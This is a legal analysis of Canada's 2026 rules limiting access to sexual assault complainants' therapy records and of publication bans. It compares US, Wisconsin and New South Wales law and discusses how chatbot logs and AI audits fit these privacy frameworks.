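The rules apply in prosecutions for listed sexual and trafficking offences, and for any other offence that is sexual in nature or committed for a sexual purpose. The limits on obtaining records protect other witnesses as well as the complainant.

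### An application from start to finish

Suppose a man charged with sexual assault says the police have the wrong person. A friend of the complainant has told the police that the complainant once said she had told her psychologist that a different man attacked her. The defence learns of this from the prosecution's disclosure and wants the psychologist's notes.

The accused has to apply in writing to the trial judge, and can't do so at a preliminary inquiry. The application must identify the notes, name the psychologist and explain why the notes contain evidence that could raise a reasonable doubt.

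Like the 1997 law, the Act lists eleven assertions that are not enough on their own, whichever kind of record the accused wants:

- Four are about the file: it exists, it relates to treatment, it relates to the alleged assault, or it dates from around the time of the assault or the complaint.
- Three are about the complainant as a witness: the file may contain an inconsistent statement, may bear on her credibility, or may bear on her reliability merely because she has had treatment.
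- The other four are that the file may reveal allegations of sexual abuse by someone else, or that it relates to her sexual activity, her sexual reputation or whether she complained promptly.

Several of these assertions describe the man's request quite well, but even together they would not be enough, so he also needs the friend's statement. In *Mills*, the Supreme Court let an accused rely on a listed assertion if something specific in the case supported it, and the same reading would probably help him here. He still has to establish that the notes *contain* this evidence, and he has only a second-hand report of a conversation with a psychologist.

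At least 60 days before the hearing, the accused must serve the application on the prosecutor, the psychologist, the complainant and anyone else he knows the notes are about. The judge can shorten this period. The accused may not deliver the complainant's copy himself.

The judge can't order the psychologist or the complainant to pay costs for taking part in the closed hearing. Both have a right to a lawyer, although the records rules don't specify who pays. In *Rethinking Justice*, the Office of the Federal Ombudsperson for Victims of Crime had urged the federal government to fund legal advice and representation for these hearings. According to the Criminal Lawyers' Association's *Position paper* (2026), the provinces already pay for the vast majority of lawyers courts appoint under the regime.

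To order the notes brought to court, the judge must find that the accused followed the procedure, that he met the threshold and that production is necessary in the interests of justice. The judge must consider eight factors:

1. how far the accused needs the record for full answer and defence
2. its value as proof
3. how much privacy people can reasonably expect in it
4. whether the request rests on a discriminatory belief or bias
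5. the possible harm to the dignity and privacy of anyone the record is about
6. society's interest in the reporting of sexual offences
7. society's interest in complainants getting treatment
8. the effect on the integrity of the trial

After reading the notes in private, the judge may call another closed hearing if it would help. The test at this stage is stricter. The notes must contain evidence that is likely to raise a reasonable doubt and is not available from any other source. The judge goes through the same eight factors again.

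The accused needs some outside evidence of what the notes say before the judge will read them. But if that evidence is good, the prosecutor can argue that the accused already has another source and doesn't need the notes. In the example, the friend could testify about what the complainant said. A judge might reasonably reply that a psychologist's note from the time is different evidence from a friend's memory. The Act doesn't settle this question, which could decide many applications.

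A judge who releases the notes can require that addresses, phone numbers and workplaces be removed, and can forbid the accused and his lawyer to disclose the contents to anyone else without the court's approval. The prosecutor normally gets a copy too. The judge must give reasons for granting or refusing the request, and either side can appeal the ruling as a question of law.

The Act also forbids using a released record in any other proceedings, such as a custody dispute. As worded, the ban covers only records released under the subsection on ordinary records, but judges release therapy notes under the next subsection. This looks like a drafting error, since the ban mentions therapeutic records by name, and a court would probably apply the ban to therapy notes anyway. Until one does, a judge can get much the same result by imposing a condition against disclosure.

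A prosecutor who already has an ordinary record may now give it to the accused without an application if it directly relates to the alleged offence or if the prosecution plans to use it. This partly answers Chief Justice Lamer's objection in *Mills*, but not for therapeutic records, which the prosecutor can hand over only if the person they concern agrees. Without that consent, the accused has to meet the same thresholds as for a psychologist's file.

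### Using a record at trial

The accused may also already have a therapeutic record, perhaps because the complainant emailed it to him or a judge released it. To use it as evidence, he must pass the strictest test in the Act. The record must be likely to raise a reasonable doubt, and there must be no other evidence capable of raising one.

| Decision | Ordinary record | Therapeutic record |
|---|---|---|
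| Should the judge read it? | Likely relevant, and necessary in the interests of justice | Contains evidence that could raise a reasonable doubt, and necessary in the interests of justice |
| Should the accused get it? | Likely relevant, and necessary in the interests of justice | Contains evidence that is likely to raise a reasonable doubt and is not available from any other source |
| May the accused use it at trial? | Relevant, with significant value as proof that the danger of prejudice does not substantially outweigh | Likely to raise a reasonable doubt, and no other evidence is capable of raising one |

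Under the last two tests for therapeutic records, the accused must show that he can't get the same evidence elsewhere to obtain the notes, and that nothing else in the case could raise a reasonable doubt to use them. Suppose the man in the example also has phone location data that puts him across town. A jury might acquit him on that data, or it might decide that he had left his phone with someone. Because the data could raise a reasonable doubt, the notes stay out on a literal reading of the second test. The better his other evidence is, the harder it becomes to use the notes, even though a jury might be persuaded only by the two together.

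The application must include a sworn statement explaining how the record is likely to raise a reasonable doubt. The applicant first sends it to the prosecutor and the court, now at least 60 days ahead instead of the previous seven. As before, the complainant takes part only if the judge agrees to hold a hearing. A judge who admits a therapeutic record must explain why no other evidence could raise a doubt.

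For ordinary records, the Act lets the prosecutor, the accused and the complainant apply jointly if they all agree, and the judge can rule on paper within 30 days. Parliament excluded therapeutic records from this procedure. A complainant's consent can therefore allow the accused to see her therapy notes, if the prosecutor has them, but it doesn't put them before the jury.

### The argument in Parliament

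In *Rethinking Justice*, the Office of the Federal Ombudsperson for Victims of Crime had called for the higher threshold. The office reports to the justice minister but works at arm's length from the justice department. It suggested either the "innocence at stake" test or "class protection", which would shield therapy records as a category. The "innocence at stake" test already existed in Canadian law, but according to the Criminal Lawyers' Association, the courts had reserved it for the identity of police informers and what clients tell their lawyers.

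The ombudsperson, Benjamin Roebuck, defended the bill before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights on 20 April 2026 (*Evidence of meeting #25 for Justice and Human Rights*, 2026). He cited his office's national survey of survivors of sexual violence, in which 20% had avoided counselling because they feared a subpoena for their records, and 13% had not reported to the police for the same reason. He also argued that records applications in the middle of a trial cause delays, and that an accused person could still get any record they really needed.

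These figures are better evidence than the older survey that Justice Canada cited, which did not measure how many people stayed away. But they rely on respondents' own explanations, and they can't show how many survivors will act differently under the new law. The new threshold can affect a survivor's decision about seeing a counsellor only if she knows about it and trusts it, and a lawyer would still have to tell her that a judge might release the notes.

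Roebuck (2026) writes in *Submission to the House of Commons Committee on Justice and Human Rights* that therapy notes often contain descriptions of symptoms, a clinician's hypotheses and things a client was only exploring, and that a reader can mistake the effects of trauma for signs of lying. He asked Parliament to direct judges to treat the notes with this in mind, but the new records rules contain no such direction.

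The Criminal Lawyers' Association, which represents nearly 2,000 lawyers, led the opposition to the threshold. Many of its members act for complainants as well as accused people in these applications. In January 2026 it agreed that therapy records deserve a high degree of protection but said the old law already provided it and prevented fishing expeditions. It called the new test an "impossible burden" because the accused would have to show that he can win with a record he has never seen. It predicted a constitutional challenge and a greater risk of wrongful convictions. At a Senate committee on 12 June, Cassandra Richards repeated the request to drop the test (Criminal Lawyers' Association, 2026).

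The Canadian Bar Association's *Bill C-16*, a submission for a much broader group of lawyers, was milder. The association generally did not oppose separate treatment for therapy records. It objected that the test becomes stricter at each stage, which it thought would confuse people and prolong litigation. It also doubted that a judge could decide before the trial whether any other evidence might raise a reasonable doubt, since the judge would not yet have heard it.

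I think the bar association's other objection is the most important one for judging how the threshold could harm innocent people. The association argued that doubt often builds up from several pieces of evidence, so a note that proves little alone may matter a great deal once the complainant has answered questions about it. It was replying to the natural defence of the new test, which is that the test can't harm innocent people because a record that couldn't raise a reasonable doubt wouldn't have changed the verdict. How much harm the test does therefore depends on whether judges assess the record in isolation or together with the other evidence.

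Some supporters wanted the bill to go further. Zaccour (2026), in *Recommended amendments regarding Bill C-16*, wrote for the National Association of Women and the Law that diaries, child protection files and the records of sexual assault crisis centres are just as sensitive as therapy records. She wanted the higher threshold to cover all of them, for every criminal offence. Whether Parliament drew the line in the right place depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop people avoiding licensed therapy, it makes sense to leave out diaries, but less sense to leave out crisis centres where unlicensed staff give counselling, because their clients are also looking for help and have the same reason to stay away.

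Parliament kept the threshold and the narrow definition but changed another provision the defence lawyers had complained about. They said the bill would have required the accused to serve the complainant at the first stage of an application to use records he already had. Under the final Act, she gets her copy only after the judge agrees to hold a hearing.

The votes on Bill C-16 are weak evidence of support for its records rules, because Parliament voted on the whole bill, which also covered sentencing, femicide, deepfakes and trial delays. The House of Commons passed it by 192 to 133 on 11 June, a week after the government won a vote to limit debate (Parliament of Canada, *C-16, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026). The Senate passed it without amendment seven days later. Among the early reactions collected in Schmitz's *Federal Protecting Victims Act proposes wide-ranging & some contentious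 criminal law changes* (2025), the strongest opposition came from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, whose quoted objections concerned trial delays.

### Would the threshold survive a Charter challenge?

The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-16* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill might affect Charter rights, accepts that the higher threshold may engage the rights to a fair trial and to full answer and defence. Its reasons for thinking the change constitutional are that the Supreme Court had upheld the existing records rules and that the bill keeps the features that let an accused present relevant evidence.

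The first reason is weak because the Court upheld rules with a lower threshold. The statement also describes a single higher threshold that applies at every stage. It omits the requirements that the evidence be unavailable elsewhere and, at trial, that no other evidence be capable of raising a doubt. A defence lawyer would probably attack these requirements first.

A bigger problem for the 2026 law is the rule in *Mills* that an accused must get any record he needs for full answer and defence. The 1997 law satisfied that rule through the phrase "necessary in the interests of justice". For therapeutic records, Parliament kept the phrase in the test for letting the judge read the file but left it out of the test for giving the file to the accused. A judge who has read the notes and thinks the defence needs them must still refuse to release them unless they are likely to raise a reasonable doubt.

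A court that wanted to save the law could hold that a record is "likely to raise a reasonable doubt" if it would do so in combination with the other evidence. The Supreme Court interpreted the word "significant" in a similarly generous way in *Darrach*. The words "no other evidence" are harder to interpret this way. A court might limit them to other evidence on the same point, but the law does not state that limit.

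As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported decision applying the new threshold. This is unsurprising because, with the normal 60 days' notice, an accused who applied on the day the rules took effect could not have had a hearing before mid-September. Also, no one may publish a decision on production unless the judge allows it.

The Supreme Court decided a case on the sexual history rule on 16 October 2026. It upheld an order for new trials for two people facing human trafficking and sexual services charges, because they should have been able to question the complainant about the commercial side of her earlier sex work (Karadeglija, 2026, *Supreme Court decision says sexual history relevant in some cases*). The charges came before the new Act (Mach, 2026, *SCC*), and the decision leaves the therapy threshold untested.

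### Conversations with a chatbot

No known ruling decides whether the regime covers a complainant's conversations with a chatbot, so what follows is a reading of the statute.

A conversation with ChatGPT about an assault is almost certainly not a therapeutic record, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't a legally entitled health professional. The definition doesn't depend on a record's contents, so it makes no difference whether the user treated the chatbot as a therapist or the conversation reads like a therapy session.

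If a psychologist asks a client to talk to a chatbot between sessions and the two of them later discuss the conversation, it is arguably a record produced in the course of therapy. If the client prints out an old conversation and the psychologist puts it in her file, the copy might count as a therapeutic record while the original on the developer's servers does not. The defence could then try to get the same words from the developer under the easier test.

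Most conversations about an assault would probably be ordinary records, a category that covers "any form of record" with private personal information. That definition is broad enough to include them without mentioning AI, although the same Act refers to "artificial intelligence software" in its definition of an intimate image. Notes that a developer's model writes about a user, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, would seem to fit as well.

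Courts' treatment of text messages supports this reading. According to the Criminal Lawyers' Association, defence lawyers routinely ask judges to screen texts and emails because the Supreme Court told them in *J.J.* to be cautious when unsure whether something is a record. Law Times' *Probative value of some text messages outweighs privacy concerns* describes a case in which an Ontario judge screened messages between a complainant and her former husband under the old rules and admitted some of them. Under *J.J.*, a chatbot conversation about trauma or suicidal thoughts would probably qualify as a record, while a request for a recipe would not.

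A prosecutor could object that users can't expect privacy from a company whose staff may read their chats. But the majority in *Mills* thought that people keep some privacy in what they share for a particular purpose. It is uncertain how far this helps a user who has accepted a developer's terms of use.

If these conversations are ordinary records, an accused who wants them from a developer must apply to the trial judge and meet the lower threshold. The Act would not stop an auditor or regulator from reading them, because this part only limits what an accused may obtain or use in a sexual offence case.

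That threshold matters more for chatbot logs than for diaries. A chatbot log has the user's exact words, usually with a date, so the defence may find it more useful than counselling notes, whose reliability the *Mills* majority doubted. If a complainant described the assault to both a psychologist and a chatbot, the accused could get the chatbot transcript but not the psychologist's notes.

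## Bans on publishing a complainant's identity

When a complainant testifies, reporters and members of the public are usually in the courtroom. They hear her name and often a good deal about her life. A publication ban lets them stay and listen, but makes it an offence to publish her identity.

### How section 486.4 works

In a sexual offence case, the judge must impose a ban under section 486.4 if the complainant, the prosecutor or a witness under 18 asks for one. The judge must also tell the complainant early on that she can ask, and may impose a ban even if nobody does. In cases about child sexual abuse material, the judge must impose a ban to protect the identities of the children shown, even without a request.

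In Canada, victims under 18 can get a mandatory publication ban whatever the crime, according to the Government of Canada's *Publication Bans for Court Cases* (2024). An adult victim of a robbery has to persuade the judge to order one. The judge weighs the risk of harm, the right to a public hearing and society's interest in people reporting crimes.

Leaving out the complainant's name may not be enough to comply with the ban. The same fact sheet lists the place of the offence, her relationship to the accused and the accused's name as details that could identify her. Suppose one newspaper names the accused, a swimming coach, and another reports only that a local coach is on trial for assaulting his stepdaughter. Neither story names her, but anyone who knows the family and reads both will know who she is. An editor must therefore consider what other outlets have printed and what people in the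 area already know.

The ban protects only certain people. In a case described in the Canadian Media Lawyers Association's *Pub Bans and Sealing Orders*, Justice Strekaf held that the siblings of a child who had died were not "victims" under section 486.4, so she had no power to grant a ban on their behalf.

### Why the judge has no choice

In *Canadian Newspapers Co. v. Canada* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an earlier version of this rule. A man in Ontario was on trial for sexually assaulting his wife, and she asked for a ban. A newspaper company argued that the law violated freedom of the press. Ontario's Court of Appeal had kept the ban but struck out the words that required a judge to grant it on request.

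The government conceded that the law limited press freedom, so it had to justify the limit under section 1 of the Charter, which it did not have to do in *Mills*. The newspaper conceded that encouraging victims to report was important enough to limit a constitutional right, and that a ban would help. It argued only that judges should be able to refuse a ban.

Justice Lamer, writing for the Court, replied that a discretionary ban would defeat the purpose of encouraging women to go to the police. A woman makes that decision long before any judge rules on a ban, and if the judge might refuse, she can't count on staying anonymous. Lamer also thought a mandatory ban restricted the press only slightly, because journalists could attend the trial and report everything except her identity.

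Three years later, in *Seaboyer*, the Court struck down a law because it gave judges almost no discretion. The two decisions are consistent because a rigid rule about evidence can lead to the conviction of an innocent person, whereas a rigid ban on publishing names doesn't keep any evidence from the jury. The risk of wrongful conviction is also why survivors can't have the same certainty about their counselling notes under the records regime.

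The evidence that the certainty of a ban leads more people to report was fairly thin. According to the copy of the judgment in Law Web's *Name of victim of sexual assault should be kept confidential* (2012), the government relied on studies of sexual assault and the testimony of a rape crisis centre coordinator. People who had not reported mainly feared how police or prosecutors would treat them, the trial itself, and publicity or embarrassment. A ban addresses only the fear of publicity. The Court inferred that certainty would increase reporting, and cited no figures on how many more people would report.

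The Court also left two questions open. The Court of Appeal had pointed out that publishing a complainant's name may bring forward witnesses who can help the accused, such as someone she had falsely accused before. Lamer called this point vitally important to a fair trial but irrelevant to press freedom, and declined to rule on it because the accused had never formally raised it. He also limited the decision to bans requested by or for the complainant, warning that the same arguments might not justify a ban requested by a prosecutor who was not acting for her.

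### Bans that a judge can refuse

The Supreme Court of Canada has made other publication bans much harder to get. In *Dagenais* (1994), four members of a Catholic order facing trial on charges of abusing boys wanted to stop the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, from showing a fictional mini-series about similar abuse. A judge banned the series across the country until their trials ended. An appeal court narrowed the ban to Ontario and a Montreal station, and the Supreme Court then lifted it altogether.

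Under the *Dagenais* test, a ban must be necessary to prevent a real and substantial risk to the fairness of a trial, and its benefits must outweigh the harm to free expression. A ban is not necessary if a milder measure would work, such as moving the trial or questioning jurors about what they have seen.

In *R. v. Mentuck* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada extended the test to other serious risks to the administration of justice. Prosecutors wanted to keep the identities and methods of undercover police officers out of the news. The Court refused the full request and restored a one-year ban on publishing the officers' identities.

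Neither case settled when privacy alone could justify secrecy. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021) concerned a prominent couple found dead in their home, in what police were investigating as homicides. The trustees of their estates persuaded a judge to seal the probate files, and a Toronto Star reporter challenged the order. The Court set out three requirements for anyone who asks a judge to limit openness:

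1. Openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest.
2. The order is necessary, because reasonable alternatives would not prevent that risk.
3. The benefits of the order outweigh its harms.

The Court held that privacy counts as an important public interest when a person's dignity is at stake. It used "dignity" to mean control over how people present core aspects of themselves to others. Embarrassment or distress is usually not enough. The information must reveal part of what the Court called a person's "biographical core", and the judge must consider how far it would spread and how much of it is already public. The Sherman files contained nothing that sensitive, so the trustees lost.

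Someone's conversations with a chatbot about wanting to die would probably belong to the biographical core. But the test presumes that court files are open, which is why the trustees had to justify secrecy. Chat logs start out private, so an auditor who wants to read them has to justify access.

Even health information does not always meet the test. In a 2024 ruling collected by the Canadian Media Lawyers Association, the prosecution and the defence both wanted to remove "irrelevant personal medical information" about a man named Sert from a court-ordered assessment. The court refused most of the permanent publication ban and sealing they requested.

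The Supreme Court of Canada also distinguishes limiting publication from limiting access. In *T.W.W. v. His Majesty the King* (2024), an appeal about a complainant's sexual history, the prosecution asked for a closed hearing and a partly sealed file. According to National Magazine, Justice Michelle O'Bonsawin wrote that these measures restrict openness more than a publication ban does because they keep people from the material entirely. She held that the prosecution had not shown why a milder measure would fail. The Court instead banned publication of any details of the sexual activity at issue, apart from the alleged offence.

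### Names the American press may print

American law makes it much harder to punish someone for publishing a victim's name. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter read the name of a 17-year-old rape victim, who had died, in charging documents at the courthouse, and reported it on air. Georgia made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name, and her father sued the broadcaster for invading his privacy. The US Supreme Court held that a state can't penalise the accurate publication of a name taken from court records open to the public.

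*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) went further. A sheriff's department put a report with a rape victim's full name in its press room. A trainee reporter copied it, and the newspaper printed the name against its own policy. The victim's mother then received calls from a man who threatened to rape the victim again. The victim won $100,000 in damages, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. It held that a state may punish a newspaper for printing truthful information it obtained lawfully only when the punishment is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order.

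The Court did not rule out every such penalty. It relied partly on the government having released the name itself, and partly on a gap in Florida's law, which covered mass media but not a neighbour who spread the name maliciously.

American authorities therefore have to protect a name mainly by not releasing it. Judges can still limit what a party does with material it gets through a lawsuit, as one did with ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. But an auditor's promise of confidentiality binds only the auditor. If conversations leaked, a newspaper that had done nothing unlawful to get them would have a strong defence for printing them. A Canadian ban applies to everyone, whether or not they agreed to it. Without such a ban, there is more reason to remove identifying details before an auditor sees the records, or to let fewer people read them.

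### When the ban bound the complainant

A publication ban that applies to everyone also applies to the complainant it protects. In 2021, a court convicted and fined a woman from Kitchener, Ontario, for breaching the ban on publishing her own identity, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Publication ban reforms give sexual assault victims control over their story*. She won on appeal.

Some complainants did not know about the ban, because a prosecutor could obtain one without asking them. According to openparliament.ca, the lawyer Robin Parker told a parliamentary committee that most complainants were unaware of the ban and that she would venture to say none were consulted beforehand. This was a practitioner's impression, not a count, but Parliament treated the problem as real. *Canadian Newspapers* had also left undecided the bans that a prosecutor seeks other than on the complainant's behalf,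 and a prosecutor who has not asked her can't be sure of acting on her behalf.

Reforms that took effect on 26 October 2023 require a prosecutor who applies for a ban to find out whether the complainant wants it. The prosecutor must also tell her when the ban is in place and explain that she can have it changed or lifted. The section does not expressly let a judge refuse the prosecutor's request because the complainant objects, so she may have to get the ban lifted afterwards.

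A complainant who wants a publication ban changed or lifted can apply herself or ask the prosecutor to apply for her. The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Procedure for Applications to Vary or Revoke a Publication Ban* (2024) describes how. The court does not consider the accused's opinion, and it must agree without a hearing unless the change might affect the privacy of someone else under a ban. For example, if two sisters accuse the same relative, one may want to speak publicly while the other wants to stay anonymous.

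A complainant can also speak about herself anywhere while keeping the ban, provided she does not intentionally or recklessly identify another protected person. This exception covers her own disclosures but does not clearly cover a newspaper that repeats them, so a complainant who wants to give an interview under her own name may be safer having the ban lifted.

The 2026 Act left section 486.4 unchanged but added rights to the Canadian Victims Bill of Rights. Victims can now expect prosecutors to consult them about a ban and tell them if a judge makes one, and they can ask for it to be changed or lifted. The Act also lets complainants speak about themselves despite the separate bans on publishing applications about their records or sexual history.

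### The ban on publishing applications

These separate bans automatically cover the application and the closed hearing. If the judge rules that a record or sexual history is admissible, the media may report that ruling and the reasons. By default, a ruling on production may not be published, whichever way the judge decides.

Complainants and witnesses may talk publicly about their own part in an application, but the accused has no matching exception to the ban. A man who thinks a judge wrongly withheld a therapy file can argue this on appeal, where disclosure is part of the administration of justice, but he can't publish his application to show people why he needed the file. The public therefore finds it hardest to check the rulings that may deprive the defence of evidence.

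### An audit report that quotes nobody

Unlike the records regime, which limits what evidence reaches the courtroom, a publication ban limits what can be reported outside it. The ban doesn't deprive the judge and jury of any evidence, except testimony from witnesses who might have come forward after seeing the complainant's name.

An AI audit could work similarly. An auditor might read 1,000 full conversations in which users mention suicide, then publish the number of harmful replies and a general description of them, without quoting any of the conversations. The auditor would still have all the evidence, and readers would learn how often the chatbot failed without seeing what any user wrote.

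Readers would have to trust the auditor's labels, though. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other roughly 75% of the time. At that rate, two reviewers would disagree on 250 of 1,000 replies, so one could report 100 harmful replies and the other as many as 350. Readers couldn't tell which count was more reasonable without seeing the text.

The public also couldn't check whether the descriptions are fair. "The chatbot discouraged the user from telling family" might refer to one clumsy sentence or to weeks of pressure. If the developer disputed the finding, it could consult the conversations, which the public couldn't see.

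An audit report without quotations withholds more than a section 486.4 ban does. The Supreme Court accepted that ban partly because reporters could hear the whole case and publish everything except the complainant's identity. The audit report also omits what the chatbot wrote, and no reporter was present when the auditor read it. For the public, this is closer to a sealed file, which needs a stronger justification.

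A closer equivalent would be to print the important passages without identifying details. The chatbot's replies are probably easier to publish than the user's messages, but they often repeat what the user said. A rare illness, a small town and the date of a parent's death could identify someone to a relative even in a report without names. If an auditor can't remove such details without making the passage meaningless, a second auditor could read the same conversations under the same restrictions and publish their own count. Readers still couldn't judge the conversations themselves, but they would see how much the result depended on who did the labelling.

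Other information can be public from the start. Law360 Canada's *SCC rules on interplay of informer privilege & open courts* describes the secret trial of a police informer in Quebec, which became known only after an appeal court heard the case in private. In its 2024 ruling, the Supreme Court told judges who must close a trial to keep it as open as they can. An auditor could likewise publish that an audit took place, how the conversations were selected, the instructions for labelling them and how often the reviewers disagreed. These details would not normally identify a user, so they need not be withheld to protect users' identities.

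## Stricter and looser rules in the United States, Australia and England

In Canada, an accused person who wants a complainant's counselling notes usually has to first persuade a judge to read them in private. Courts elsewhere disagree about what the accused should have to show, and some don't even let the judge read the notes.

### Ritchie: the judge searches for the defence

A Pennsylvania jury convicted George Ritchie of rape, incest and related offences against his 13-year-old daughter. Before the trial, he had asked for the files of Children and Youth Services, the agency that investigates child abuse. He thought they might name helpful witnesses and include a medical report from an earlier investigation in 1978. The agency refused because state law made its files confidential, with exceptions including one for court orders. The trial judge declined to order disclosure. He had not read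 the whole file, and he accepted the agency's word that it held no medical report.

In *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge should search Ritchie's file for material evidence, meaning evidence with a reasonable probability of changing the result of the trial. Pennsylvania's highest court had held that Ritchie's lawyer should be able to search the whole file, because an advocate may notice things that a neutral judge would miss. Under the Supreme Court's rule, an accused must first offer a plausible basis to think that the file contains material evidence. If the judge found any in Ritchie's file, Ritchie would get a new trial.

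The Court thought this protected the accused well enough. He can ask for specific items he knows about, and the judge must release anything that becomes important as the trial goes on. The Court also thought that children and neighbours would be less willing to talk to the agency if defendants could search its files, but it gave no figures.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that an earlier statement may be useful for subtle reasons, such as a fact the witness left out or a different order of events, and that a judge may not see why this matters. In this case, for example, the daughter had not mentioned the assaults to the agency in 1978, although she later said they were already happening then. Both sides knew this. If it had appeared only in the file, a judge might have passed over it because children often delay reporting abuse, while a defence lawyer would probably have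 asked her about it at length.

Four of the justices also thought that the right to confront witnesses applies only at trial and gives no access to records beforehand. That was one vote short of a majority, and *Safeguarding the Opportunity for Effective Cross-Examination* (2021) describes the point as not perfectly settled. The Court did not decide what would happen if a state closed a file to everyone, including judges.

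### Jaffee: no weighing case by case

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Jaffee v. Redmond*, a civil case, in 1996. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen in 1991 and then had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. Allen's family sued and asked for the notes from those sessions. Redmond and the social worker defied an order to hand them over, so the judge told the jury it could assume that the notes were unfavourable to Redmond. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

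An appeal court overturned the award. It recognised a privilege for therapy, a right to keep the conversations out of evidence, but would have let judges override it when the need for the evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. The Supreme Court kept the privilege and rejected the override. A patient has to decide what to tell a therapist before a judge rules on whether it can be disclosed, and the majority wrote that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all." Canada's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about publication bans in *Canadian Newspapers*.

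The majority answered that the privilege deprives the courts of little evidence, because patients who fear disclosure would not have made the statements without it. This is true only of patients who would have kept quiet. If 100 patients have something relevant to tell a therapist and 20 of them would hold it back without the privilege, the courts lose no evidence from those 20, but they do lose what the other 80 would have said anyway.

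Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar objection in dissent. He asked how therapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed, and noted that no privilege protects what people confide to their mothers. He said the rule would cause "occasional injustice", and thought it worst when the rule stops someone from proving a valid defence.

The privilege is also less certain than the majority's reasoning suggests. It applies in federal courts, while each state has its own version with its own exceptions. In a footnote, the Court said it expected the privilege to give way if only the therapist's disclosure could prevent serious harm. According to *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a chapter in a legal text, federal courts have since split over whether a therapist who may warn others about a dangerous patient may also testify against that patient.

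### Wisconsin ends private review

From 1993, judges in Wisconsin could privately read a complainant's therapy records even if a private therapist held them. From 2002, the accused had to show a reasonable likelihood that the records contained information necessary to decide guilt or innocence and not available elsewhere. Information was "necessary" if it tended to create a reasonable doubt that might not otherwise exist. This test is close to the one Canada adopted for therapeutic records in 2026, so Wisconsin's experience is some evidence of how such a test works in practice.

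The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Alan S. Johnson* (2023) called the test unworkable and abolished it by five votes to two. Johnson, charged with sexually assaulting his son and daughter, had asked a judge to read his son's counselling records. The majority objected that the test required a strong showing about records nobody had seen, but also required judges to read the records in close cases. It compared two earlier appeals in which the defence had made similar claims about what the complainant discussed in counselling. One court found the claims sufficient and the other called them pure speculation. Canadian judges could have the same difficulty, since under *Mills* they should also read a record when in doubt.

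In Wisconsin, complainants could refuse to let the judge read their records, but then they could not testify. Justice Jill Karofsky, who agreed with the majority, described three prosecutions that fell apart as a result:

- In the 1993 case that created the rule, the complainant would have had to hand over 27 years of treatment records. She refused, and the accused pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and got probation.
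- A man charged with repeatedly assaulting his stepdaughter faced up to 160 years in prison. He served four months in jail after she refused.
- A former police chief faced more than 30 years on charges that included sexually assaulting a child. The complainant would not release 18 years of records, and he ended up paying only court costs.

In the police chief's case, the court ordered the records partly because the complainant had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which can affect memory. Karofsky cited research that about 75% of sexual assault victims have such symptoms a month after the assault, so the same reasoning could open most victims' records.

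These cases are strong evidence against the rule that barred the complainants from testifying, but weaker evidence against letting a judge read the records. Canadian judges can review records privately, but Canada doesn't have that rule, so a complainant there can't block production by giving up her testimony.

The majority's main legal argument was that *Ritchie* concerned a file held by the state, which has a duty to disclose evidence that helps the accused, while a private therapist has no such duty. The majority also held that letting a judge read a therapist's notes is itself harmful, because patients will be less open if they know a judge might see them.

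Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote in dissent that the majority had not replaced the old procedure with anything. She also disagreed with the majority about false accusations. The majority cited studies that put false reports of sexual assault at between 4.5% and 6.8%, while acknowledging that it is hard to establish which reports are false. It doubted that people who make false reports often admit it to a therapist. Bradley replied that the low rate is little comfort to the falsely accused, and that counselling records can matter when an accusation rests on a false memory. I find her second point convincing, because someone with a false memory has nothing to admit, but the notes may show how the memory developed.

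The decision binds only Wisconsin. Bradley listed seven states whose courts had applied *Ritchie* to records held by private health care providers, and the majority accepted that a state may choose to let judges review such records privately, as Iowa does by statute. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW majority overrules Shiffra/Green* (2023) reminded defence lawyers that judges there can still review confidential records that are not privately held. If a complainant gives the same account to a private therapist and a child protection agency, a judge may therefore be able to read only the agency's record of it.

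### New South Wales: a privilege with exceptions

The Australian state of New South Wales has protected complainants' counselling communications since 1997, according to the NSW Public Defenders' *Sexual Assault Communications Privilege (SACP)* (2014). The defence cannot get them for preliminary proceedings such as bail hearings. For a trial, it needs the court's permission before it can issue a subpoena.

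The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Sexual assault communications privilege*, a guide for judges, sets out three requirements:

1. The document will have substantial value as proof, alone or together with other evidence.
2. No other evidence on the same matters is available.
3. The public interest in admitting the evidence substantially outweighs the public interest in keeping the communication confidential and protecting the complainant from harm.

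In 2025 the state's criminal appeal court held that "will" means something more than "more likely than not", but less than inevitable.

A judge may read the notes before deciding whether the accused has met this test, though the law doesn't require it in every case. The judge can then apply a strict test to the notes themselves, which avoids much of the guessing about their contents that troubled the Wisconsin court. But a judge may also read a complainant's notes when the accused never had a good reason to ask for them.

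The privilege covers more than Canada's category of therapeutic records. The counselling can be about any harm and can predate the alleged assault. The counsellor needs relevant training, study or experience but not a licence, so experienced, unlicensed staff at a crisis centre would probably qualify. The person must also be counselling at the time. In a 2015 case, the court refused the privilege for conversations with child protection officers who had counselling qualifications but were investigating.

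The complainant can take part throughout. *Sexual Assault Communications Privilege* (Feiner, 2021) explains that she can appear in the proceedings and claim the privilege herself. The court must make sure she knows about the privilege and has a reasonable chance to get legal advice. She doesn't have to reveal who her counsellor is. In one case summarised by the legal software company LEAP, the complainant's lawyer could address particular documents, while the defence had not seen them and could argue only in general terms.

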